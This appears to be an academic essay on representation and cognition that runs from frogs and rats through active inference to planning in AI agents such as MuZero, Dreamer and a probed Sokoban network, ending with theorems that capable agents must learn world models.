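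Wu replies that a physical description does not explain why the resulting states count as representations. But on Millikan's theory, they count because representing something just is having this kind of history and use. This theory might be false, perhaps because of the swampman case, but that would not make it circular.

Wu's argument is more convincing about the requirement that the system register its own errors. Nothing in the story gives the frog this ability, so Millikan's theory does not explain representation in Wu's demanding sense. But Wu has not shown that only a system with representations could fill this gap. Evolution might have gradually added a mechanism that compares expected with actual results, just as it added the connection to the tongue.

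Wu is right, against Dretske, that a system needs a suitable causal structure before learning can give its states functions, but that structure need not have content. For example, a connection might grow stronger whenever sugar reaches the gut, without representing sugar. Dretske is more vulnerable on other points. His original 1981 analysis of indication referred to what someone already knows, and knowledge has content, though he later dropped this reference when he applied the analysis to the simplest representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that suitable background conditions, such as the perceiver not being distracted, may be difficult to specify without mentioning mental states. Dretske also has to explain how rewards shape behaviour without assuming that the animal desires them, because desires have content too.

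The wolf classifier depends on earlier representations. Each change in its weights can be described with simple arithmetic, but people had given the labels their content before training began. The frog's ancestors needed no labels, because those that caught too little food left fewer descendants.

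## The bacterium and the rat: cognition as reasoning about possible futures

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line while its nutrient supply improves and turns in a random direction when the supply worsens. A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops, and before it moves again, cells in its brain fire as though it were already running down one of the paths. Both organisms adjust their behaviour to their surroundings, but according to the possible-futures requirement, only the rat is a good candidate for cognition, because only it seems able to work out what would follow from an action before taking it.

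This requirement is stricter than those of Dretske, Millikan or Fodor. On their theories, a frog's signal can have content even if the frog never considers keeping its tongue still. One reason for the stricter requirement is the suspicion that a signal like the frog's does not represent anything.

### Relays and representations

Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that cognitive scientists use the word "representation" too freely, often relying on what he calls the receptor notion. Akagi explains in *Representation Re-construed* that, on this notion, a state s represents a state of affairs p if p regularly and reliably causes s. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, the frog's fly detector, and the mechanism that makes a Venus flytrap close on an insect would then all count as representations.

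Ramsey's objection, known as the job description challenge, is that anyone who calls an internal state a representation should be able to say what it does in the system that makes it a representation and not merely a cause. A gun's firing pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the bullet, but we can explain this without saying that the pin represents the trigger. The frog's signal seems to play the same role, since it connects an event at the eye to a movement of the tongue. Function-based accounts add that the signal has a function, but the firing pin also has one, which is to pass on a push.

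One response is to restrict the receptor notion. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that scientists attribute natural representations only to systems they regard as organisms. This would explain why they talk about representations in frogs and not in guns. But a flytrap is an organism too, and the restriction doesn't identify anything the signal does for the frog that the firing pin doesn't do for the gun. It would also exclude artificial systems unless someone chose to regard them as organisms.

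### Maps that guide action

Ramsey accepts that some internal states meet his challenge, namely those that work like maps or models. These are structural representations. The relations between their parts mirror relations in a target, and they guide behaviour because they do. The philosophers Rick Grush, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski have all defended accounts along these lines. Grush, for example, suggests that the brain contains models of the body that it can run without moving, to predict how a movement would turn out. Four conditions emerge from this work:

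1. **Structural match.** Relations between parts of the vehicle mirror relations between parts of the target, as distances on a road map mirror distances on the ground.
2. **Guidance of action.** The system acts on the structure, and its success depends on how good the match is.
3. **Use in the target's absence.** The system can use the structure when the target is not affecting it, as a traveller can plan a route the night before.
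4. **Detectable error.** The system can sometimes discover that the structure is wrong, as the traveller does on reaching a river where the map shows a bridge.

A structural match is easy to find. Two structures match if we can pair each part a of the first with a part f(a) of the second so that whenever a relation R holds between parts a and b, a relation S holds between f(a) and f(b). With enough freedom to choose R and S, we could match almost any two things that have enough parts. A city matches its map as well as the map matches the city, but the city does not represent the map. Whether something is a representation therefore depends mostly on the other three conditions.

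Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, focuses on whether a system can detect its own errors. If a mousetrap closes on his finger, nothing in the trap registers that it has not caught a mouse. A robot that checks its stored data for accidental changes can detect a discrepancy, but this is not enough either, because the check need not involve what the data are about. Miłkowski accepts two methods discussed earlier for detecting relevant errors, comparing independent sources of information and noticing that an action has failed. He adds that a system could predict its next input and compare the prediction with what arrives.

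In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin (2021) denies that any of this answers Ramsey. He argues that some receptors have every functional feature that defenders of structural representation appeal to. A thermometer, for example, is a receptor with at least one of these features, because the heights of its column are in the same order as the temperatures that cause them. Since receptors are merely causal relays, Facchin concludes that structural representations are too.

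One could accept Facchin's comparison and conclude instead that these receptors were representations all along. The comparison is also least convincing for structures that can be used while their target is absent. A thermometer's column follows the surrounding temperature and cannot run through the temperatures expected tomorrow. If a receptor could do this and use the result to decide what to do, calling it a relay would leave out its most interesting ability.

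### What happens in a rat's brain at a fork

The best-known evidence that an animal uses an internal map in this way comes from place cells in the rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place, so researchers who record many cells at once can estimate the rat's location from their activity alone. Sometimes the estimate differs from the rat's actual location in an informative way.

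Suppose a rat's path runs through locations A to G. When the rat is at A, the cell for G may also fire. Miłkowski describes experiments by Adam Johnson and David Redish in which many of these spikes corresponded to places ahead of the rat. These "sweeps" cover less than a metre, and the rat usually reaches those places within a few seconds. They do not occur when a rat runs in a wheel, so running alone does not produce them. When rats stopped at a difficult choice in the maze, the sweeps ran ahead down one possible path and then the other.

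A second pattern appears in sharp-wave ripples, bursts of hippocampal activity that last 100 to 200 milliseconds and oscillate 140 to 200 times a second. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded them in rats that were searching for food in an open arena and returning to a known goal. During the ripples, place cells fired in sequences that tended to trace a path from the rat's current position to the goal. The sequences predicted where the rat would go next even when it had to reach the goal from a new starting point, so they were not just replays of one familiar journey.

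To choose between paths, the rat also has to evaluate them. Matthijs van der Meer and Redish propose that the hippocampus predicts where a path leads and that the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, evaluates the predicted outcome in light of the rat's current needs. Cells in the ventral striatum respond both to rewards and to cues that predict them, as this proposal requires. If the rat takes the path and finds no food, the difference between the expected and actual reward can correct later predictions. Miłkowski argues that the prediction can therefore be false for the rat itself, not only for a scientist watching it.

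The evidence supports some of the four conditions better than others. The order of the cells' activity matches the order of places along a path, and the cells fire even when the rat is not at those places. It is less clear how this activity guides the rat. Miłkowski acknowledges that little is known about how expectations become linked to particular actions, or whether ripples and sweeps use the same system of evaluation. Like probing a neural network, decoding a path from place cells does not show that the information is used.

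Some researchers doubt that rats rely on maps at all. Rats often prefer simple visual cues, and they sometimes fail to reach a goal when a map would have helped. Still, some rats have returned to their starting point in complete darkness, without smells to follow or whiskers to feel the walls. This shows that rats can track their position from their own movements, but not that they compare routes. The sweeps are more relevant to the possible-futures requirement because they concern places the rat has not yet reached and may decide not to visit.

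### Free energy and three imaginary creatures

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, propose this kind of ability as a criterion for cognition. On their account, an organism is a cognitive agent only if it can detach from the present, model the outcomes of alternative courses of action, and use the results to reduce its uncertainty.

Their account uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. On this principle, an organism stays alive by avoiding observations that are improbable for an organism of its kind, such as a fish's observation that it is on dry land. The organism has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to hidden states of the world and to the observations that those states would produce. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, in *The evolution of brain architectures for predictive coding and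 Active Inference*, define the free energy of an observation as follows:

F = D[Q(x) ‖ P(x | y)] − ln P(y)

- y is the observation, and x is the hidden state that caused it.
- P(y) is the probability of the observation according to the model. Its negative logarithm, −ln P(y), is called surprise.
- P(x | y) is the probability that the model, correctly applied, gives to each hidden state after the observation.
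- Q(x) is the probability that the organism currently gives to each hidden state.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q(x) is from P(x | y). It is the sum over all x of Q(x) ln[Q(x) / P(x | y)], and it is zero if the two are the same.

Because D is never negative, F is never less than the surprise. An organism usually cannot calculate the surprise directly, since it would have to consider every possible cause of its observation. It can reduce F instead, either by improving its estimate of the hidden state or by acting to change what it observes.

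Suppose a creature's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being in nutrient-rich water. It detects nutrients with probability 0.8 in rich water and 0.2 in poor water. If it detects none, the surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. If it leaves its estimate at 0.9, the free energy F is about 1.47. Lowering the estimate to the correct value of 0.69 reduces F to 1.35. To reduce F further, the creature has to move. If it then detects nutrients and updates its estimate again, F falls to about 0.30.

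The 0.9 in this example works as both a belief and a goal. A thirsty animal that learned to predict dehydration would be less surprised by it but would soon die. Pezzulo and colleagues therefore treat some of an organism's expectations as fixed, so that it changes the world to fit them. Words such as "expect" and "prefer" refer here to probabilities and do not imply conscious attitudes. Corcoran and colleagues grant that an organism can behave as if it were minimising free energy without performing any such calculation.

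They then describe three imaginary creatures, each with a more elaborate generative model than the last. The reactive creature is a much simplified version of *E. coli*. It has a fixed expectation of plentiful nutrients and compares each sample of the water with the one before. If conditions are improving, it keeps swimming, and otherwise it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It cannot remember where it has been, and a brief fluctuation may make it leave a good patch.

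The hierarchical creature also models slower changes. It lives in a liquid that thickens on cold nights, making it harder to swim. At first it responds to the extra effort by tumbling more often. Eventually its internal clock comes to predict the hours when swimming is hard, and it saves its most demanding chemical processes for the day. This is an example of allostasis, which adjusts the body before a need arises, whereas homeostasis corrects a disturbance after it has begun. The creature will still start its day at the usual time on an unusually cold morning, and it would adapt only slowly if moved to the other side of the world.

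Corcoran and colleagues hold that cognition begins with the counterfactual creature, which can simulate actions before it takes them. Suppose sunlight dries up patches of food. The creature can work out what would happen if it tumbled in a sunny environment or in a shady one. If its surroundings are probably sunny, it can stay in the shade even while its food is declining, and risk tumbling only when the food has nearly run out. It can also act to find out which kind of environment it is in.

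### The expected free energy of a policy

F concerns an observation that the organism has already made. To choose between policies, or possible sequences of actions, the counterfactual creature has to evaluate observations it has not made yet. It does this with a different quantity, expected free energy, which Corcoran and colleagues divide into risk and ambiguity. For a single future observation, the formula is:

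G(π) = D[Q(y | π) ‖ C(y)] + Σₓ Q(x | π) H[P(y | x)]

- π is a policy, such as "turn left".
- Q(y | π) is the probability of each observation if the agent follows the policy.
- C(y) is the probability that the agent's preferences give to each observation.
- D is the same measure of divergence as before, so the first term is the risk that the policy will lead to something other than what the agent prefers.
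- Q(x | π) is the probability of each hidden state if the agent follows the policy, and Σₓ adds up the results for all hidden states.
- H[P(y | x)] is the entropy of the observations that state x could produce, which is −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x), summed over y. The second term is therefore the ambiguity, or how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the hidden state.

For a policy with several steps, the agent adds the values of G for each step and should prefer the policy with the lowest total. The ambiguity term gives the agent a reason to go to places where observations are informative, even if they contain no food.

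### The blocked arm

An example shows what a model adds to a record of past success. An agent has learned in a maze that it finds food with probability 0.8 when it turns left and 0.3 when it turns right. It then sees that a new barrier blocks the left arm. Which way should it turn?

Suppose the agent has stored only one value for each action. The barrier doesn't change these values, so the agent still turns left. It can learn from its failures, but if each one reduces the stored value of turning left by a tenth, that value falls below 0.3 only after ten failures.

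An agent with a model stores information about how the maze works. It can multiply the probability of reaching the end of an arm by the probability of finding food there:

| Basis for the choice | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, before or after seeing the barrier | 0.8 | 0.3 | Left |
| Model, before seeing the barrier | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | Left |
| Model, after seeing the barrier | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | Right |

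The agent with the model turns right on its first attempt, although it has never encountered the barrier. Expected free energy (G) also favors turning right. Suppose the agent's preferences give food a probability of 0.9 and it can always tell whether it has found food, so there is no ambiguity. Before the barrier appeared, G was about 0.04 for left and 1.03 for right. The barrier raises G for left to about 2.30, so right now has the lower value.

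The possible-futures requirement does not depend on the free energy principle, because an agent that simply maximises its chance of food makes the same choice. The agent must calculate the results of its actions from a model. Researchers who study learning call this model-based choice, as opposed to model-free choice, which relies on stored values.

Ward (2026) argues that a directive state, one that specifies something to bring about, represents its goal only if the system can pursue that goal through different behaviours. In the example, the same state that led the agent with a model to turn left yesterday leads it to turn right today. A tendency to turn left is enough to explain what the agent with stored values does, so nothing in that agent has to specify food as a goal.

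Behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of agent we are observing. An agent would turn right without predicting anything if it had a reflex for avoiding obstacles, or if it had already met the barrier many times and stored a separate value for that situation. A convincing test needs a change that is new to the animal and for which a simple reflex would give the wrong answer.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

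The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning. To see the difference, imagine another maze in which an experimenter puts food in the left arm on half of all days and in the right arm on the others. A rat with a good sense of smell chooses the correct arm on 80 per cent of days. An agent that cannot smell watches the rat. It could ask three questions:

1. **Association:** if the rat goes left, how likely is it that the food is there? The answer is P(food on left | rat goes left) = 0.8, because the rat's choice is evidence about the food.
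2. **Intervention:** if the agent itself decides to go left, regardless of the rat, how likely is it to find food? The answer is P(food | do(left)) = 0.5. The word "do" indicates that the agent sets the action itself, so the action is not evidence about where the food is.
3. **Counterfactual:** the agent went right today and found nothing. Would it have found food if it had gone left? The answer is yes, with a probability of 1, because the food must have been on the left today.

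An agent that had learned only the association would overestimate its chances of succeeding by going left without following the rat. To answer the counterfactual question, an agent must combine its knowledge of how the maze works with what happened on a particular day.

Corcoran and colleagues mostly use "counterfactual inference" to mean what Pearl calls intervention. Their creature predicts what it would observe if it carried out a policy, and it needs only such predictions to choose a policy by its expected free energy. They also use the term for reflection on how a past decision might have turned out differently, which is counterfactual in Pearl's sense. They mention a study of apparent regret in rats as one piece of evidence that rodents are sensitive to counterfactuals. But a creature could choose well without being able to consider what it should have done in the past, so the possible-futures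 requirement is best understood as a requirement to reason about interventions.

### Is anticipation enough?

In a 2021 reply in *Biology & Philosophy*, which had published the criterion, critics argue that allostatic control is enough for cognition. They agree that being alive differs from being cognitive, but they see no reason to draw a sharp boundary between organisms that simulate alternatives and those that merely learn, remember and make decisions. They think the criterion makes cognition too intellectual. In their view, cognition began with organisms that coordinated sensing and movement, and it doesn't require a nervous system.

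Their evidence comes from organisms without brains. When an animal swallows *E. coli*, the bacterium first becomes warmer and later runs short of oxygen. Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues found that warming the bacterium from 25 to 37°C makes it start shutting down its oxygen-based metabolism while oxygen is still available. They then let bacteria evolve in conditions where oxygen rose after the temperature did, and these bacteria stopped preparing for a shortage.

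A slime mould can anticipate events within its own lifetime. In another experiment, researchers kept slime moulds at 26°C and 90 per cent humidity but exposed them to cooler, drier air three times at hourly intervals. The moulds slowed down each time, and again when a fourth exposure would have been due, even though the air did not change.

The critics describe these organisms as choosing actions that reduce expected free energy, since each accepts a disadvantage now to avoid a worse state later. They also cite simulations in which agents that chose actions this way learned the most useful models of their surroundings.

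The organisms themselves, though, probably do not select actions in this sense. An observer could calculate that shutting down early has a lower expected free energy than waiting, but natural selection could have produced the response without the bacterium comparing the two. The reversed experiment supports this interpretation, because the response took generations of evolution to change. The slime mould learns much faster, but it may only be predicting one event and responding in one way, as the hierarchical creature does with its clock. The simulated agents do evaluate alternative actions, but they show only that this would be useful to a bacterium, not that any real bacterium does it.

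Corcoran and colleagues would count a bacterium such as *E. coli* as cognitive if experiments showed that it seeks out information to plan its next move. They would withhold the label when a simpler allostatic explanation is enough.

A harder case for them is a zebrafish experiment that Pezzulo and colleagues describe. A fish began each trial in a white zone that turned red or blue. To avoid an electric shock, the fish had to stay if the zone turned red and swim to a red zone if it turned blue. In a third of the fish, researchers found a group of neurons whose activity reflected the difference between how the scene should move as the fish swam and how it actually moved. These fish were better at avoiding the shock. When the researchers stopped the scene from responding to swimming, the fish kept beating their tails, perhaps because the difference never went away.

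Pezzulo and colleagues think a simple allostatic model could explain these results, although the fish may have a more sophisticated one. If the simple explanation is right, the fish has learned a rule, predicts the effects of its own movement and responds to its errors, but it never compares alternatives. Corcoran and colleagues would then have to say that none of this is cognition. The critics' complaint is more persuasive here than for bacteria, because psychologists routinely study abilities like these as cognition.

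Evolutionary history does not determine where the boundary should be. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that planning developed gradually from simpler loops that predict and correct errors, perhaps because it benefited foraging animals. Gradual change can still produce an ability that some animals have and others lack, as it did with flight. Corcoran and colleagues accept that if sophisticated cognition is just a more powerful form of allostasis, it would be better to drop the sharp boundary and treat cognition as a matter of degree.

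### Cognition, representation or only planning?

Corcoran and colleagues treat reasoning about possible futures as a requirement for cognition, not for representation. They say that the reactive and hierarchical creatures already represent things, and that cognition involves using representations in a particular way. They note that others, including Grush, have instead used detachment from the present to decide whether a system has representations at all. Someone who agrees with Ramsey about relays might prefer that test, and say that the reactive creature responds to chemicals without representing them.

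It is less clear whether the requirement marks cognition as a whole or only planning. Recognising a friend's face does not seem to involve comparing possible actions, and neither does realising that "The horse raced past the barn fell" is a complete sentence. The criterion can allow for this because it applies to agents, not to each of their processes. A person who can plan is a cognitive agent, and recognising a face may be one of the things this agent does. But if someone lost all ability to consider alternatives and could still recognise friends and follow a story, it would be strange to say that this person no longer thinks.

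Corcoran and colleagues could answer that perception involves choices too. An animal that listens to one bird and not another has selected a way to gather information, and on their account this requires evaluating what each option would reveal. If so, the person in the example may still be comparing possible actions even if they cannot plan a journey. This makes the requirement more plausible for human perception but harder to test, since an animal's attention might just follow the loudest sound. Without evidence that the animal has compared the options, the requirement is more convincing as an account of planning than of all cognition.

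The requirement also doesn't restrict where content comes from. A car's navigation system stores a network of roads, with an estimated travel time for each. If a road closes, the system can calculate how long every alternative would take and recommend a route that no driver has tried. It therefore works out what would follow from actions nobody has taken. But engineers decided which numbers in its memory stand for which roads, so these numbers have derived content.

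The network matches the roads whether or not anyone interprets it, but this match does not give it non-derived content. A missing road, like a wrong reading on a fuel gauge, counts as an error only because of what people use the device for. The system's preference for short journeys also comes from people. Corcoran and colleagues offer their criterion for living organisms, so they need not call the navigation system cognitive, but they would be excluding it on the additional ground that it is not alive, rather than for failing to model alternatives.

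The frog is the opposite case. Any content its signal has is non-derived, but the frog may never compare one action with another. A rat at a fork is more likely to meet both requirements, because nobody assigned its place cells the locations they stand for, and the cells seem to fire in sequences that match paths the rat has not yet taken.

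## Game-playing agents that plan

MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, compares actions before taking any of them, and nobody assigned a meaning to the internal states it uses to do so. A car's navigation system also compares untried routes, but engineers decided which of its numbers stand for which roads. MuZero is therefore a better test of whether an artificial system could have non-derived content and also meet the possible-futures requirement.

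### How MuZero looks ahead

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched through future positions using the rules of the game, which its programmers had supplied. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe how it chooses a move:

1. A representation function h turns the observations so far, such as images of the board, into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
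2. A dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces a predicted reward and a new hidden state: (r¹, s¹) = g(s⁰, a¹). Applying g again with another move gives s², and so on.
3. A prediction function f takes a hidden state and produces a policy p, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value v, which estimates the rewards still to come: (p, v) = f(s).
4. A procedure known as Monte Carlo tree search repeats steps 2 and 3 along many lines of play, concentrating on moves that p favours or that have led to high values so far.
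5. MuZero selects a move at random, with a higher probability for moves that the search tried more often. It then observes the result and starts again.

Suppose g predicts one point for moving left in a video game and none for moving right, while f assigns the resulting states values of 2 and 5. If future points are discounted by 10% per step, moving left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and moving right is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A search one move deep would therefore favour right, although left scores more immediately.

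MuZero learns all three functions together from games it has played. The training program takes a stretch of a past game, applies h to the first position, and then applies g with the moves that MuZero actually made. It adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the following loss, adding up the errors for the first position and the next five steps:

loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

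Each ℓ measures the gap between a prediction and its target. The targets are the actual reward uₖ, the policy πₖ that the search produced at that point, and zₖ, which is the final result in a board game and an estimate based on later rewards in a video game. The last term discourages large weights.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of the human level, compared with 1,921 per cent for the best earlier system, which had no model. MuZero learned Go with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it still matched AlphaZero, which had a perfect model, in searches of up to ten seconds. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites later versions for environments involving chance and for controlling video compression.

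### Does the hidden state represent the board?

The loss does not compare the hidden state with the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the hidden state has no environment semantics, and that MuZero need not be able to reconstruct what it observed. In a racing game, for example, the hidden state can leave out clouds that don't affect the race. MuZero can also use one hidden state for two positions that call for the same moves and lead to the same rewards.

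A structural representation does not have to look like what it represents, so the hidden state may be one and not only a useful intermediate quantity. A map of an underground railway distorts distances and leaves out most of the city, but it preserves the order of the stations. MuZero's training favours a similar match between moves on the board and steps in the model. If playing move a in position b leads to position b′, the predictions that f makes from g(h(b), a) should be close to those it makes from h(b′), because both are trained on the same targets.

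This match requires only that the predictions agree, so the hidden state MuZero computes by simulating a move can differ from the one it computes after seeing the result. The match also covers only what affects rewards, values and the choice of moves.

MuZero does better on the other conditions for a structural representation. Its search uses hidden states to choose moves, and these states concern positions that have not occurred and may never occur. Training compares its predictions with later rewards and results and corrects the errors, but this stops once the weights are fixed. There is also evidence that the model helps MuZero learn. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a comparable network on Ms. Pac-Man without a model or search, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

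It therefore seems reasonable to call the hidden states structural representations of how a game can develop, at least while MuZero is searching. It is less clear that they represent the layout of the board. A state might mean "the white king is exposed" or only "White will probably lose, and these are Black's best moves". The training objective permits either, so finding out which is right would require probes and activation interventions.

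### Dreamer's simulated practice

MuZero uses its model whenever it chooses a move, but Dreamer agents use theirs mainly to practise. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, Dreamer trains a world model on its stored past experience. Given the current hidden state and an action, the model predicts the reward, the next hidden state, and whether the episode will continue. Dreamer must also reconstruct each image's pixels from the hidden state, so the state must keep information that MuZero's could discard.

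Dreamer then uses the model to learn how to act. Each simulated sequence starts from a state in Dreamer's stored experience. A network called the actor selects an action, the model predicts the result, and the actor selects again. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Both networks learn entirely from these simulated sequences. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this method with planning at each step. In the real environment, the actor uses the current hidden state to choose an action without a search.

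This matters in cases like the blocked arm of the maze. If the model has simulated barriers during practice, the actor may turn right the first time it meets a real one. But Dreamer computes possible futures and compares left with right during training. At the moment of choice, the actor only applies what it learned. If the practice never included anything like a barrier, the actor cannot work out a new answer on the spot.

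The third version, DreamerV3, performed well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, though *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that it did so only occasionally. MuDreamer, a later variant, does not reconstruct pixels, so its hidden state is closer to MuZero's in this respect. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap continued the main Dreamer series in *Training agents inside of scalable world models* (2025).

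### A Sokoban player with no built-in search

MuZero and Dreamer have a built-in component for predicting the future. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent built without such a component or a search procedure. Engineers call such an agent model-free because of how they built it, but it could still have learned a model during training.

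The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times before each move. The agent trained on 250 million moves.

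Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right and never.

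Each of the smaller probes received only the 32 numbers for one square. These probes did far better than probes that received the corresponding part of the puzzle itself, so they were not just working out the answers from the visible layout. Adding the numbers for the neighbouring squares hardly improved the results, which suggests that the network stores its predictions about a square at the matching place in its activations.

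When Bush and colleagues displayed the answers for the whole grid, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some puzzles the network first extended a path along an obvious but impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the plan predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

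Bush and colleagues then intervened on the plan, using puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. The vector that a probe uses to recognise an answer can also be added to the activations to promote that answer. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. In some puzzles they changed the route the agent would walk, and in others the route it would push a box along. They tried each change on 200 puzzles and, as a control, repeated it with vectors from untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the agent solved by the long route.

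| Layer | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control vectors also worked fairly often, and their success varied widely, so disturbing the network may sometimes be enough to change the route. But the trained vectors did better in every comparison, and by a large margin in the third layer. This is good evidence that the network uses the information that the probes decode. The researchers marked a direction on only one square of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest.

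The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a poor route gives way to a better one. The probes also detect what the agent is going to do, not what would happen if it did something else. A network could improve a route by learned rules, such as "extend the path away from a wall", without predicting the outcome of each option. But Bush and colleagues found that the agent also planned in puzzles where walls appeared and disappeared, which it had not encountered in training. This resembles the test with the new barrier and makes it less likely that the agent relies on a fixed set of stored responses.

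### Must a robust agent learn causes?

The Sokoban study examined a single type of network. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent of any design must learn how its environment works to cope well with changes to it.

Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision D to obtain a high utility U. The environment consists of variables connected by cause and effect, and the theorem assumes that:

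- the agent's decision does not change any of the variables that affect its utility, apart from the decision itself;
- the best decision depends on the environment, so no single policy is best in all circumstances;
- the agent can adapt to any local intervention σ, which changes the value of a variable without reference to the others, and to any random mixture of such interventions;
- the agent knows which change has occurred but gets no chance to practise afterwards.

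Let π_σ be the agent's policy after change σ, and π*_σ the best possible policy. The agent's regret is the utility it loses by not following the best policy. If the regret is never more than δ, so that

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ for every σ,

then for almost all environments one can work out an approximate causal model from the agent's policies. The model includes a graph of what causes what and, for each variable v, an estimate P′ of how its probability depends on its direct causes, pa(v):

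|P′(v | pa(v)) − P(v | pa(v))| ≤ γ(δ)

The error γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With an imperfect agent, the graph may omit some weak causal connections. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The proof relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose an agent chooses between boots and shoes. Boots are better by one unit if the path is slippery and worse by one unit if it is dry. An analyst wants to know p, the probability that the path is slippery if someone turns on a sprinkler. She tells the agent that the sprinkler will be on with probability q, and that otherwise someone will dry the path. The expected advantage of boots is then q(2p − 1) − (1 − q). If the agent switches from shoes to boots at q = 0.625, the advantage must be zero there, which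 gives p = 0.8.

The analyst can then find the probability, now called p, that the path is slippery if someone forces the sprinkler off. If p is low, an agent that expects either the sprinkler to be forced off or the path to be dried will choose shoes whatever q is, so the analyst needs a different alternative. She tells the agent that the sprinkler will be forced off with probability q, and that otherwise someone will make the path slippery. The expected advantage of boots is then q(2p − 1) + (1 − q). If the agent switches from boots to shoes at q = 5/9 (about 0.56), p is 0.1. Since 0.1 is much lower than 0.8, she can conclude from the agent's choices of footwear alone that the sprinkler makes the path slippery, and not merely that the two tend to occur together. In Pearl's terms, the agent's policies contain the answers to questions about interventions.

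Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Few agents could adapt to every such change, however, and the theorem requires adaptation even to changes in variables the agent cannot observe. Richens and Everitt expect that agents able to adapt to fewer changes will have learned less.

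The first assumption also excludes chess, Sokoban and most other tasks in which an agent acts repeatedly, because a move changes the position that determines later rewards. Richens and Everitt thought they could remove this restriction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites work by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) that extends the result to some sequential decisions.

### Must an agent with many goals learn to predict?

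In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a further theorem about agents that act repeatedly in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe the current one. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities.

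The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without any randomness. Goals can be sequences, such as "go to the kitchen and then turn on the dishwasher", and can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer". The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Let P(ψ | π) be the probability that policy π achieves goal ψ. The theorem assumes that for every goal ψ of depth n or less,

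P(ψ | π) ≥ (1 − δ) max P(ψ | π′),

where the maximum is over all possible policies π′. So if δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. An analyst can then use the policy to calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P = P(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101. At depth 2 the bound is 0.68, which rules out very little.

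The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets. Pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability P, and the agent must pull it ten times, returning to it after each attempt. The agent achieves its goal if it first presses a red button and the door then opens at most r times, or if it first presses a blue button and the door then opens more than r times. If P is 0.7, a perfect agent presses blue when r is 6, because the door will open more than six times with probability 0.65. It presses red when r is 7, because the door will open at most seven times with probability 0.62. From this switch, the analyst can infer that P is between about 0.64 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range, but an imperfect agent may switch a little too early or late, which widens it.

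Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and this error decreased as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

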